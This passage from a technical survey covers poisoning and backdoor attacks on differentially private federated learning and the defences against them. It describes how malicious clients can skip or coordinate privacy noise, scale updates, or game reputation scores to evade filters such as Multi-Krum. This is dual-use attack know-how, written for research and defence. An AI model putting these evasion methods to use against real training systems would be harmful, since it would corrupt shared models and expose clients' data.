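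FoolsGold would penalise five identical updates, but fake clients can attack through their privacy settings instead. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) describes fake clients that choose a very small ε, which lets them add a lot of noise to the average while looking like clients that want strong privacy. A smaller ε does more damage but is easier to detect.

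Some of the evidence comes from outside federated learning. Wu and Konstantinidis surveyed reputation systems in general and found that none of those they reviewed for connected devices explicitly addressed fake identities or collusion. Their survey doesn't measure how often these attacks succeed against federated training.

### From a manipulated score to a privacy budget

A limited search found no study that measures how a manipulated score affects a client's privacy budget. Madabushi and colleagues include four attacks in their threat model for MURIM, but none targets the score, which affects pay rather than noise. The case for a link between poisoning and privacy budgets therefore rests on evidence about its separate parts.

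There is good evidence that scores affect clients' weights. *FLARE* weights clients by reputation, and GDR and RFFL, two of the methods that ACE defeated, use a running average of a client's score as its weight. In the ACE tests, the attacker gained influence but didn't use it to harm the model.

DPxFin, by Kanagavelu and colleagues, also uses the score to set the noise. Its equations suggest that an attacker could get the top score without predicting anything. In the earlier example of ten banks, 10,000 parameters, C = 1 and σ = 1, a bank that leaves out its noise in the first round is at a distance of about 30 from the provisional model, while the other banks are about 94 away. It scores about 0.69 and the other nine average about 0.01, so it gets almost nine-tenths of the weight, whether its clipped update is helpful or harmful.

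This calculation exaggerates the effect if the banks use DP-SGD, where noise makes up less of each update. A server could also catch a bank that leaves out the required noise by checking whether each update is long enough to contain it, as Xiang and colleagues do. But a server that only measures distance would rate that bank as more reliable because its noise is missing.

A high score also lets the attacker add less noise, which matters only if something such as trusted hardware enforces the noise level. In that case, moving from the bottom tier to the top one cuts the noise variance to one twenty-fifth, so a harmful update reaches the server more clearly. An attacker using ACE loses little privacy by adding less noise, because its predicted updates come from models that every client has already received and reveal nothing new about its own data.

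A victim whose score falls would add more noise and have less weight. Its privacy would improve, but the model would learn less from its data. In DPxFin, noise and score affect each other, so an attack in the first round could keep the victim in the bottom tier for the rest of training. The attack that Pejo and colleagues tested would be a poor way to do this, since the attacker's own score fell even more than the victim's.

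Score-based noise also gives an attacker who wants to learn about a bank's customers a reason to raise that bank's score, because the bank will then add less noise. DPxFin's quotas make this possible in principle. With ten honest banks, three use a noise factor of 0.2, two use 0.5 and five use 1.0. If ten fake banks join and add much more noise than the rest, they fill the bottom half of the ranking. Six of the honest banks then use 0.2 and the other four use 0.5, although none of them has changed its behaviour.

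The honest banks' updates would then be easier to attack if someone intercepted them. Banks are difficult to fake, so the risk is greater for a service that lets anyone join. Letting each client set a ceiling on ε would limit this loss of privacy, provided the client's own software enforced it.

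## Whether privacy noise limits poisoning or hides it

Privacy noise limits how much any one client can change the model, but it also makes clients' updates harder to tell apart. Some researchers have therefore treated differential privacy as a defence against poisoning, while others have shown how attackers can use it to hide malicious updates. Which effect matters more depends mainly on who clips the updates and adds the noise.

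### From privacy to robustness

If changing one client's data barely changes the distribution of trained models, poisoning that data can't change the distribution much either. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) made this argument for centrally trained models. It showed that private learners resist an attacker who can corrupt only a few training items, and that this protection weakens as the number of corrupted items grows.

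With personal budgets, the bound follows from changing one client at a time. Suppose an attacker controls clients 1, 2 and 3. Under pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, poisoning client 1's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε₁. Poisoning client 2's data as well adds a factor of at most e^ε₂, and client 3's data a factor of at most e^ε₃. For any set A of compromised clients, the total factor is therefore at most

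e^(sum of εᵢ over all clients i in A).

The same bound applies to an attack's success rate, averaged over the randomness of training. Suppose a clean model mislabels 2% of pictures containing the trigger with the attacker's label. The table shows how high poisoning could raise that rate.

| Compromised clients | Sum of budgets | Largest factor | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at ε = 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9% |
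| Three at ε = 1 | 3 | 20 | 40% |
| Two at ε = 0.5, one at ε = 3 | 4 | 55 | 98% |
| Three at ε = 3 | 9 | 8,100 | 99.99% |

In the last two rows, multiplying 2% by the factor gives more than 100%, so the limits there come from applying the bound to the attack's failure rate, which starts at 98% and can shrink by at most the same factor. A guarantee that the attack will fail once in 8,000 attempts has no practical use.

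The bound is weakest for clients with loose budgets, and one such client can weaken it more than several with strict budgets. Keeping this attack below 50% requires the compromised clients' budgets to total less than about 3.2. A single client at ε = 10, the top of the range that Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable for privacy, is far above that. If a server loosens a trusted client's budget from 0.5 to 3, the factor for that client alone rises from 1.6 to 20, so a client that has manipulated its trust score could loosen the limit on how much it can poison the model.

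Two details of the privacy accounting weaken the bound further. When δ is nonzero, the probability of an outcome can also rise by an added amount, about 5δ for three clients at ε = 0.5 and about 420δ for three at ε = 3. DP-SGD software also usually measures the effect of adding or removing a client, not of altering its data, so the bound compares the poisoned model with one trained without the three clients. Comparing it with a model trained on their honest data means removing each client and then adding it back, which squares the factor, raising it from 4.5 to 20 at ε = 0.5.

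### Who has to apply the clipping and noise

The bound holds only if the training procedure actually clips the attacker's contribution and adds the noise.

A trusted server can ensure this at client level. With a clipping norm of 1, it would shorten the earlier example's poisoned update of (−51.8, −0.6) to length 1, then add noise the attacker could not predict or remove. The attacker can send any update, but clipping keeps its effect within the bound used in the privacy analysis.

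When clients run DP-SGD themselves, the bound can still hold if the attacker can change the data but not the software. But the guarantee applies to individual records, so the exponent is the sum of ε over all the poisoned records. If a client has 1,000 poisoned records at ε = 0.5 each, the exponent is 500 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

If clients add their own noise and the attacker writes the update directly, local differential privacy does not bound the poisoning, because it limits what an honest client's message reveals about its data and does not restrict what a dishonest client may send.

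### Certificates under a trusted server

In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) turned the argument into certificates, which are proofs that a given number of attackers cannot change a given prediction, whatever attack they use.

The main certificate from Xie and colleagues starts from the model's average confidence in each class. If this is 0.9 for the top class and 0.1 for the runner-up, and the attackers' privacy budgets (ε) add up to s, poisoning can lower the top class to no less than 0.9e^(−s) and raise the runner-up to no more than 0.1e^s. The prediction is guaranteed to hold as long as 0.9e^(−s) is larger than 0.1e^s, which means that s must be below half of ln 9, or about 1.10. The certificate therefore covers two attackers at ε = 0.5 or ten at ε = 0.1, but not one at ε = 3. Xie and colleagues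 state the result for a single shared ε, where s is ε times the number of attackers, and include terms for δ that this example leaves out.

The certificate is strongest at an intermediate ε. A smaller ε reduces each attacker's influence, but it also requires more noise, which makes the model less confident in choosing between the two classes. In a test with 200 clients and a model that told handwritten zeros from ones, the best ε was about 0.63. At that level the model was 97% accurate without an attack, and the certificate covered up to about four malicious clients. The best ε was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and about 0.22 for judging the sentiment of tweets from 805 users. When the digits were spread unevenly between clients, the certificate covered fewer attackers because the model was less confident.

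Only four of the 200 clients were malicious, and the tasks were easy, with two classes each. The digit and photo tests also used δ = 0.0029, more than half of 1/n for 200 clients, whereas the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

Computing the certificates also uses up the privacy budget they depend on. They apply to the average prediction over many possible training runs, so a server has to train many models to estimate that average, and each model uses the clients' data again. The main experiments used 1,000 models with ε = 0.63 each, which gives a total ε of 630 under the simplest composition rule. Training fewer models uses less of the budget but makes the estimate less certain. On CIFAR-10, a certificate against four attackers at 80% confidence required a total ε of 10.15. A server that trains only one model avoids the extra privacy loss, but the certificate then guarantees little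 about that particular model because it covers only the average.

The experiments also tested real attacks, and clipping provided much of the protection against them. Multiplying the malicious updates by 50 or 100 barely changed the backdoor's success, because the server clipped them all to the same length. The strongest attacks did nearly as much damage as the theory allowed when there were few attackers, but much less than it allowed when there were many. Either stronger attacks exist or the bound is too pessimistic.

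A second set of experiments used record-level privacy with ten clients who followed the protocol. At ε of about 0.4 on the digits, the certificate covered up to about 12 poisoned records. Xie and colleagues estimate that client-level privacy at a similar ε covered roughly 1,250 records, because it counts all of a client's records as one change. Protection against poisoning therefore depends on the unit of privacy as much as on ε.

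Work on certificates of this kind continues, for example in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026). Attacks developed after the 2023 certificates do not disprove them, because the attacks apply to a setting that Xie and colleagues had left for future work, in which honest clients add their own noise and attackers do not.

### Attacks on locally private training

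*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks meant to stop the shared model from learning. Its experiments cover three systems in which clients protect their own updates: local DP-SGD, PrivateFL and LDP-FL. PrivateFL adds a private layer on each client to reduce the differences between clients' data. In LDP-FL, a client reports each parameter as one of two permitted values, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the true value.

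The attackers controlled two of 20 clients. In the simplest attack, they trained their models to make more errors, and either applied the required noise or skipped it. In a stronger attack, they also knew how many clients there were and used this to steer the average. The table gives the shared model's error rate, which would be 90% if it guessed randomly among the ten classes.

| System and dataset | No attack | Random updates | Reversed training, with noise | Reversed training, no noise | Steered average, no noise |
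|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local DP-SGD, MNIST | 5.2% | 30.9% | 84.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Local DP-SGD, Fashion-MNIST | 22.4% | 40.0% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 90.0% |
| Local DP-SGD, CIFAR-10 | 36.8% | 54.0% | 60.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| LDP-FL, MNIST | 11.3% | 56.3% | 64.1% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| LDP-FL, CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 31.6% | 53.5% | 51.9% | 84.8% |

Attackers who skipped the noise could reduce the model to guessing, as expected when no bound applies. More surprisingly, attackers who applied the noise still raised the error on MNIST from 5.2% to 84.7%. This does not contradict the privacy argument, because local DP-SGD had ε = 13 on MNIST and the guarantee covered single records, while the two malicious clients held about 6,000. The guarantee puts no useful limit on an attack of that size.

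The server in this table used a plain average. Wang and colleagues also adapted the attack to two robust aggregation rules, assuming that the attacker could read the honest clients' messages to the server. One rule was Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates instead of choosing one. With local DP-SGD and PrivateFL, the error rate passed 60% when the attacker controlled 15% of the clients and approached 80% at 20%. LDP-FL was more resistant on the two simpler datasets, where the attacker needed 20% to 25% of the clients to do serious damage.

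Stricter privacy made local DP-SGD and PrivateFL easier to attack. At ε = 0.75, an attacker who controlled 5% to 10% of clients could mount a highly effective attack on either system, even with robust aggregation.

The formula for LDP-FL shows one reason why. Suppose a parameter's true value lies between −1 and 1. At ε = 2.5, a client can report only about −1.2 or 1.2. At ε = 0.75, it can report only about −2.8 or 2.8, because the choice between the two values is more random and they must be further apart to keep the average correct. An honest client's reports average out to its true value, which is at most 1. A malicious client can report 2.8 every time, which gives it more than twice the influence it would have at ε = 2.5, and an honest client could have sent any one of those reports.

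Noise harms the model even when nobody attacks it, so the attack isn't responsible for all of the damage at low ε. In one test, LDP-FL trained stably at ε = 0.674 but failed completely at 0.673, with an error rate of about 88.7%. When a model is already this close to failing, even a weak attack can make it fail.

### How noise hides a malicious update

Attackers who skip the privacy noise can send any update they like, but the server might detect them. *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Hossain, Badsha and colleagues, 2025) explains why honest clients' noise makes detection harder. Suppose a server expects a parameter to change by at most 1 in either direction and rejects anything larger. If honest clients add noise of up to 3, the server has to accept changes of up to 4, or it will reject some honest updates.

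A malicious client can use all of this extra room. If ten clients out of 100 skip the noise and send a change of 4 in the same direction, they move the average by 0.4 in every round, while the honest clients' noise mostly cancels out. Hossain and colleagues report that their adaptive version of such an attack beat randomly corrupted devices by 6.8% to 13.8% against three anomaly detectors. Random corruption is a weak baseline, so the explanation of why the attack works is more useful than the size of the gain.

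Noise also hides the similarity between attackers' updates. Suppose two malicious updates have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each client then adds noise of length 100 in a model with 10,000 parameters. The expected cosine falls to about 0.009. Unrelated noise produces cosines of about ±0.01 by chance, so cosine similarity no longer reveals that the two updates are related. In 2020, *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* warned that defences against model poisoning had difficulty detecting fake clients under differential privacy.

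Li and colleagues measured this masking effect in 2026, using backdoor attacks on local DP-SGD. Thirty of the 120 clients took part in each round, and a fifth of the participants were malicious. The server used one of six existing defences, which compare updates with each other, examine how the clients' models behave, or have other clients test them. The attackers did not know which defence they faced.

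Li and colleagues compared three attack strategies. Complying attackers ran DP-SGD on their poisoned data like the other clients. Bypassing attackers sent their updates without noise. Coordinated attackers added noise that made each update look ordinary but cancelled out when the server combined the updates, so the backdoor reached the shared model almost intact. Averaged over all defences and four datasets, the attack success rate was 57.5% for complying attackers, 51.9% for bypassing attackers and 90.3% for coordinated attackers.

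The next table gives the success rates on MNIST at ε = 5, with six malicious clients in each round.

| Defence | Complying | Bypassing | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 99.99% |
| Flame | 69.3% | 11.4% | 99.99% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 99.99% | 100% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | 99.96% |

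The clearest evidence that privacy noise hides poisoning comes from DeepSight, which kept only 4% of the malicious updates without noise but all of those that followed the privacy protocol. Flame also discarded nearly all the malicious updates without noise, but failed against the coordinated ones.

The evidence for the masking explanation is weaker for the other four defences, because most attacks without noise also succeeded against them. Multi-Krum and FreqFed kept 98% of the malicious updates without noise while rejecting more than half of the honest ones. FreqFed stopped complying attackers, whose updates contained real privacy noise, but let through attackers who had added none. All six defences failed against a coordinated attacker on this dataset, but noise was the main reason in only some cases.

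Weakening privacy reduced the noise that helped hide the coordinated attack, and some defences then worked better against it. At ε = 10, the attack's success rate on MNIST fell to between 11% and 14% against Multi-Krum, Flame and FreqFed, but stayed above 99% against the other three defences.

Consistent with the robustness argument, privacy noise also limited complying attackers, but only slightly. With no other defence, lowering ε from 5 to 1 reduced their success rate from 96.6% to 77.3% and the shared model's accuracy by another ten points, from 89.1% to 79.3%.

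The 90.3% average depends on a strong attacker. Coordination needs at least two malicious clients in the same round. If there are exactly two, their noise has to be equal and opposite, which is easy to notice. With two attackers among the 30 participants, the success rate on MNIST was 83.1% against Flame but only 3.9% against MESAS. An attacker could plausibly control a fifth of the clients in a small group of organisations or in an open service that accepts fake accounts. Controlling that share of hundreds of millions of phones is much less plausible.

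The text results are also weak evidence. The tweet classifiers were mostly between 55% and 66% accurate on a two-class task, so they show little about whether a backdoor can hide in a working model. The image results are weak for a different reason, which is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 needed ε = 20, a loose privacy guarantee, to reach usable accuracy.

### Adding the server's noise on top

A server could try to restore the robustness bound by adding its own noise after it combines the updates. When Li and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a large amount of noise cut the coordinated attack's success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 88.2% to 11.2%, little better than guessing.

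The honest updates in this test contained both the clients' noise and the server's, while the coordinated attackers' own noise cancelled out. In the client-level experiments of Xie and colleagues, the server added all the noise, and the digit-recognition model stayed accurate. A federation that wants the certificates would therefore do better to move the noise to the server than to add server noise on top of the clients' noise. But its clients would then have to send the server their updates without noise, which is unacceptable to hospitals that add their own noise because they distrust the server.

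Secure aggregation does not solve the problem either, because the server can't clip individual updates that are hidden from it. Clients would have to prove that they had clipped their updates correctly.

### Which claim holds under which threat model

| Who clips and adds noise | What the attacker controls | Does ε limit the damage? | Does noise hide the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted server | The whole update | Yes, through the sum of the compromised clients' budgets | No, because the server sees each update before adding noise |
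| Client software that the attacker cannot alter | The training data | Only for a few poisoned records, if the guarantee is record-level | From some defences |
| Each client | The whole update | No | Often, especially if attackers coordinate |

These conditions also determine which personal budget an attacker would want. With a trusted server, a larger ε gives a client more influence on the model, so an attacker would ask for the loosest budget available. When clients add their own noise, an attacker can ignore its budget, so it would do better to declare a very strict one, because the server would then expect a very noisy update.

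This second incentive is an inference, because both Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues gave every client in a run the same privacy budget. If it is right, DPxFin has a further problem, because a malicious bank in the bottom tier can skip its extra noise while the server still allows for more randomness in its updates than in those from the higher tiers.

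## Defences that work on noisy updates

When clients add their own privacy noise, the server has to detect malicious updates despite that noise. Most filters reject updates that lie far from the rest. Personal privacy budgets make these filters less reliable, because honest updates then differ in how much noise they contain as well as in the underlying data.

### Why distance rules reject the most private clients

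Suppose client i adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation sᵢ to each coordinate of its update uᵢ. In a model with d parameters, the expected squared distance between the noisy updates of clients i and j is

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² + d(sᵢ² + sⱼ²).

The first term comes from the data and cannot exceed 4 if clients clip their updates to length 1. The second term comes from the noise and grows with the size of the model.

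For example, 20 clients might train a model with 10,000 parameters. Ten have loose budgets and use s = 0.5, six have strict budgets and use s = 1, and four attackers send identical updates of length 1 without noise. The table gives the part of the squared distance that comes from noise.

| Pair of clients | Squared distance from noise |
|---|---|
| Two attackers | 0 |
| Attacker and loose client | 2,500 |
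| Two loose clients | 5,000 |
| Attacker and strict client | 10,000 |
| Loose client and strict client | 12,500 |
| Two strict clients | 20,000 |

The strict clients are far from everyone, including one another, and the attackers look the most typical.

Fixed thresholds have the same problem. The system in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* gives an update full weight if it lies within a lower threshold of a robust centre and no weight if it lies beyond an upper one. Noise alone would put the loose clients about 50 from the centre and the strict clients about 100, so thresholds of 60 and 90 would exclude every strict client. The system also averages each client's weights into a reputation, so the strict clients' reputations would keep falling.

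Subtracting the noise's expected contribution from each distance would remove the bias against clients with strict privacy settings. As with DPxFin, though, the remaining random variation would be much larger than the differences in the data. The correction would expose a client that left out its noise, because its distances would be too small. It would not detect the coordinated attackers that Li and colleagues tested, because their noise looks ordinary.

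### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum scores each of n updates by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the assumed number of attackers. The server then averages the m updates with the lowest scores.

With f = 4, the server in the example adds up 14 distances for each client. The attackers score about 35,000, the loose clients 67,500 and the strict clients 165,000. If the server keeps 14 updates, it keeps all four attackers and rejects all six strict clients. It would reject the same six if the attackers were honest clients with loose budgets.

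Multi-Krum can also fail when everyone uses the same noise. *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Qi, Wang and Huang, 2024) tested backdoors with 100 clients, 15% of them malicious. Its strongest attacker leaves out the noise and multiplies the poisoned update by about 100 to make it as long as a noisy one. The table shows the backdoor's success rate under plain averaging. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters.

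| Attacker's method | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the required noise | 14.5% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| Leaves out the noise | 17.1% | 2.4% | 53.6% |
| Leaves out the noise and lengthens the update | 99.8% | 98.2% | 100% |

Leaving out the noise helped the attacker little on two of the datasets, because the poisoned updates were small and the honest clients' noise still drowned them out. The attacker overcame this by scaling the updates up. Multi-Krum did not stop the scaled-up attack, which still succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on every dataset. The model's accuracy on clean MNIST images also fell to 9.8% under Multi-Krum, compared with 91.5% under plain averaging. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that are closest to one another, and this favoured the poisoned updates because they were similar while noise pushed the honest ones apart.

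The same attack would work in the 20-client example. If the four attackers lengthened their updates to 100, about the length of a strict client's noise, they would score 145,000, compared with 107,500 for loose clients and 205,000 for strict ones. Multi-Krum would still keep the attackers and reject the strict clients.

Malicious updates also become harder to tell from honest ones late in training, because updates shrink as a model converges (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Secure-CHG*). When a fifth of the clients in the paper's test relabelled cats as dogs, Multi-Krum worked for about 20 rounds, after which the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average. Privacy noise would probably make this worse, because it does not shrink with the updates. Secure-CHG therefore also uses each client's training loss, on the theory that poisoned data stay hard to fit. However, clients report this loss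 themselves, so an attacker could report a lower one.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing averages each update with its k nearest neighbours, and the server then applies a rule such as Multi-Krum. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) explains that the method was motivated by differences between clients' data. Mixing also reduces noise. With k = 5, each mixed update is the average of six updates, so the noise variance falls to a sixth if all six have independent noise of equal variance.

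Mixing can help strict clients if every client is honest. In a version of the example with 14 loose and six strict clients, a strict client's five nearest neighbours all have loose budgets. Mixing lowers the strict client's noise variance from four times a loose client's to 1.5 times, which makes rejection less likely. But only a sixth of the mixed update comes from the strict client's own data.

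Mixing would help the four original attackers, who neither add noise nor lengthen their updates, because they are the four nearest neighbours of every honest client. With k = 5 and equal weights, two-thirds of every mixed update would come from attackers, although they make up a fifth of the clients. Multi-Krum would then be choosing among updates that were all mostly poisoned.

### R2CFL: reputation from acceptance by a filter

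R2CFL, the system in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* from August 2026, bases reputation on whether a robust filter accepts a client's updates. In each round, the server mixes every update with its neighbours and applies Multi-Krum. It then calculates

Cᵢ = αĈᵢ + (1 − α)Aᵢ.

Aᵢ is 1 if the filter accepted client i and 0 if it did not. Ĉᵢ is a softer score between 0 and 1 that rises as the update gets closer to the others, and α sets the balance between the two. The client's reputation L for the task then becomes

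βLᵢ + (1 − β)Cᵢ,

where β starts at 0.95. As training proceeds, the server lowers β so that recent rounds count more, and gives neighbours with better reputations more weight in the mixing.

A second formula carries reputation over to later tasks. It gives the old reputation less weight after a below-average task than after a good one, so clients lose reputation faster than they gain it. However, the old reputation gets more weight as a client completes more tasks, so an attacker with a long good record would lose reputation more slowly.

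The main experiments had 20 clients, six of them malicious. The next table gives the results on non-IID Fashion-MNIST for model poisoning throughout training and for a backdoor attack in rounds 60 to 80. Each pair of figures gives the share of malicious clients that the filter rejected, followed by the share of honest clients it rejected.

| Filter | Model poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 99.2%, 14.6% | 96.0%, 25.6% |
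| Mixing, then Multi-Krum | 99.3%, 0.3% | 96.0%, 25.6% |
| R2CFL | 99.2%, 0.4% | 96.2%, 25.5% |
| Flame | 99.5%, 21.6% | 96.3%, 41.4% |

R2CFL did about as well as mixing without reputation, so the mixing accounts for nearly all of the improvement over Multi-Krum. The share of malicious clients that R2CFL detected fell from 96% with 20 workers to 86% with 100.

Many of the false rejections occur because Multi-Krum keeps a fixed number of updates, however the clients behave. In a test with no attackers, it kept 13 of 20 updates, rejecting 35% of the honest clients. R2CFL rejected 19% under the same conditions.

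The reputation results are weaker evidence than the detection results because they came from a simulation. In each round, the simulation rejected an honest client with a probability equal to the filter's measured false positive rate and accepted a malicious client with a probability equal to the filter's false negative rate. For the backdoor attack in the table, R2CFL's honest clients ended with an average reputation of 0.82 and its malicious clients with 0.10. No simulated attacker tried to manipulate its reputation.

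The simulation also gives every honest client the same chance of rejection, so mistakes average out over time. With unequal privacy noise, the filter would wrongly reject the same clients repeatedly. Assuming β = 0.95 and a soft score near zero, a client with strict privacy settings that was rejected in every round would see its reputation fall from 0.5 to about 0.04 after 50 rounds, below the malicious clients' average. R2CFL selects workers partly by reputation, so the client could also be excluded from later tasks.

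### FLARE: scoring after local noise

The reputation that *FLARE* calculates from noisy updates combines three measures:

- **Consistency** is the cosine similarity between a client's update and a moving average of its own past updates, smoothed over rounds.
- **Anomaly** is based on the client's distance from the average update, after dividing each coordinate by its spread across clients. The score starts at 1 and falls exponentially once this distance passes a threshold.
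- **Temporal behaviour** combines how often the client takes part with how steady its response times are.

The server gives more weight to whichever measure best separates clients with good reputations from those with bad ones. It adds 0.05 to a client's reputation after a good round and subtracts 0.15 after a suspicious round, so a client needs three good rounds to recover from one suspicious round.

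Comparing a hospital with its own past is fairer to one with unusual patients than comparing it with other hospitals, but it is still biased against clients with strict privacy budgets. Suppose two clients each send the same underlying update of length 1 in every round, but one adds noise of length 1 and the other, which has a stricter budget, adds noise of length 3. Even if each client were compared with a noise-free record of its past updates, the cosine similarity would be about 0.71 for the first client and about 0.32 for the second.

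The tests used 100 clients, all with the same noise multiplier. FLARE detected most simple attacks well but did badly against ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"). In that attack, colluding clients estimate the average and spread of honest updates, then send harmful updates that stay within the spread. FLARE's detection score under ALIE (1 is perfect) was 0.86 on MNIST, 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Privacy noise widens the spread, which lets the attackers send updates further from the average.

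The results are hard to interpret. The same ALIE figures appear in another table as model accuracy, so at least one table is probably wrong. Removing the privacy step lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 85.9% in one CIFAR-10 test, although noise normally reduces accuracy. The listed settings include neither ε nor σ, so the tests do not show that the scores work at a useful level of privacy.

### Averaging the noise out of each update

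Robust-DPFL, the defence that Qi and colleagues designed against their lengthening attack, scores each update by the absolute value of the average of its coordinates, rather than comparing clients by distance. Independent noise mostly cancels out in this average. A poisoned update's coordinates usually have a small nonzero average, and lengthening the update by a factor of 100 makes that average 100 times as large. The server sorts the scores into two groups and discards the updates in the group with the higher average score.

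| Filter | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-DPFL: accuracy | 97.4% | 76.8% | 33.5% |
| Robust-DPFL: attack success | 0.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Perfect filter: accuracy | 98.4% | 78.9% | 36.5% |
| Perfect filter: attack success | 0.2% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

These results are nearly as good as those of a filter given a list of the malicious clients. But an attacker who knows the rule could get a score of zero by subtracting the average of its update's coordinates from each coordinate before sending the update. In a network with 11 million parameters, this removes only one direction out of 11 million, so the backdoor would probably survive.

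Unequal budgets would cause problems even without an attacker. The random part of a client's score typically grows in proportion to the noise the client adds, and strict clients add more. Because the server always splits clients into two groups and discards one, it would discard a disproportionate number of strict clients.

### Noise that cancels out

The methods above are designed to work despite noise that each client adds independently. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) instead presents CAFCOR, a system in which most of the noise cancels out. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random seed before training. Both generate the same noise from the seed, and one adds it while the other subtracts it.

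Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 have the updates 2, 4 and 9. Each pair shares a noise value, which is 5 for clients 1 and 2, 3 for clients 1 and 3, and 7 for clients 2 and 3. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds the noise to its update and the other subtracts it, so the clients send 10, 6 and −1. Each message hides its client's update, but the messages sum to 15, the same as without noise.

Clients also add a little independent noise, which does not cancel, to protect the published model. If every client is honest, the average can have about as little noise as it would under a trusted server. Each client sends a running average of its noisy gradients, which further reduces the noise in each message. With the setting used on MNIST, the running average has about 8% of the noise variance of a single gradient.

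The server still needs to filter these messages, and it does so with a rule named CAF:

1. The server finds the average update and the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. It lowers each update's weight according to how far the update lies from the average in that direction. The farthest update gets a weight of zero.
3. It repeats this until the total weight falls below n − 2f, then uses the average for which the greatest variation was smallest.

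When all clients add the same amount of noise, it spreads in all directions, so attackers who push their updates the same way create a direction that stands out. But when noise levels differ in a large model, the longest noisy update can set the direction of greatest variation. CAF would then tend to remove the clients with the strictest privacy settings first, because their updates carry the most noise. Removing an honest client also leaves the noise it shared with other clients uncancelled.

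Allouah and colleagues tested 100 clients with similar data under the ALIE attack. With five attackers, accuracy was 83% on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as private training with a trusted server and no attackers. If the attackers also gave their seeds to the server, keeping the same privacy guarantee required more noise, and accuracy on MNIST fell by 8%. Training with independent local noise reached about 30% accuracy at best.

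These results are for client-level budgets of ε = 26 to 40, which are very loose, and every client had the same budget. A client with a stricter budget could share stronger noise with each partner, but that partner would then send a noisier message too, and noise shared with an attacker might not cancel.

### The three-way trade-off

Allouah and colleagues also show how privacy and robustness together limit accuracy. For a class of well-behaved training problems, and leaving out constant factors, the error that remains after long training is at most

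(f + 1)C²d log(1/δ) / (n²ε²) + fC² log(1/δ) / (nε²) + (f/n)G².

Here n is the number of clients, f the number of attackers, d the number of parameters, C the clipping norm, and G a measure of how much honest clients' gradients differ because of their data.

The first term is the harm from privacy noise, which increases with the number of attackers because they make some of the noise harder to remove. The second is also harm from noise, and it is smaller whenever the model has more parameters than there are clients. The third is the harm attackers can do by hiding among honest clients whose data differ. Loosening the privacy budget reduces the first two terms but not the third.

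With 100 clients and ten attackers, the first term is 11 times as large as with a trusted server and no attackers, while independent local noise would make it about 100 times as large as with that server. If a tenth of the clients are always attackers, CAFCOR's advantage over local noise stays at about a factor of ten as the number of clients grows. Replacing CAF with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter, makes the guaranteed error about n times worse.

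A better filter cannot entirely remove the third term. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) shows that robustness to "Byzantine" clients, which may send anything, is impossible if honest clients' data can differ without limit, because no rule could then tell an unusual client from a malicious one. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of any Byzantine-resilient method, which holds even with a trusted server.

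Robust rules can also change the privacy guarantee. Filtering updates that already contain enough noise does not weaken the guarantee, but a trusted server that filters clean updates and adds noise afterwards has to recalculate how much one client can change the result. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) addresses this problem for the trimmed mean. Suppose two clients send 0 and 1, and a third may send anything between them. The third client can move the median by up to 1 but the average by at most 1/3, so the median needs three times as much noise for the same ε.

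### Filtering updates the server cannot read

Cryptography can hide updates without adding noise, which would let a filter compare exact values. *DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one to each server. The first server subtracts the average of the parts it received from each part and sends the results to the second server. The second server does the same with its own parts, then adds each client's two results to get that client's exact difference from the average update.

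It then groups clients by how similar these differences are and how strongly they follow the main direction of variation, and discards the smaller group. A trust score accumulated over time sets each client's weight. With 50 clients, 40% of them malicious, the method reached between 94% and 96% accuracy on MNIST against three attacks designed to evade filters.

The privacy is weaker than Han and colleagues claim, because the second server can recover every client's update without colluding with anyone. Suppose three updates are 2, 4 and 9. Their average is 5, so the second server sees −3, −1 and 4. If the weights are equal, the published total is also 5, and the server can add it to each difference to recover the updates. Unequal weights do not prevent this, because the server chose them and can correct for them.

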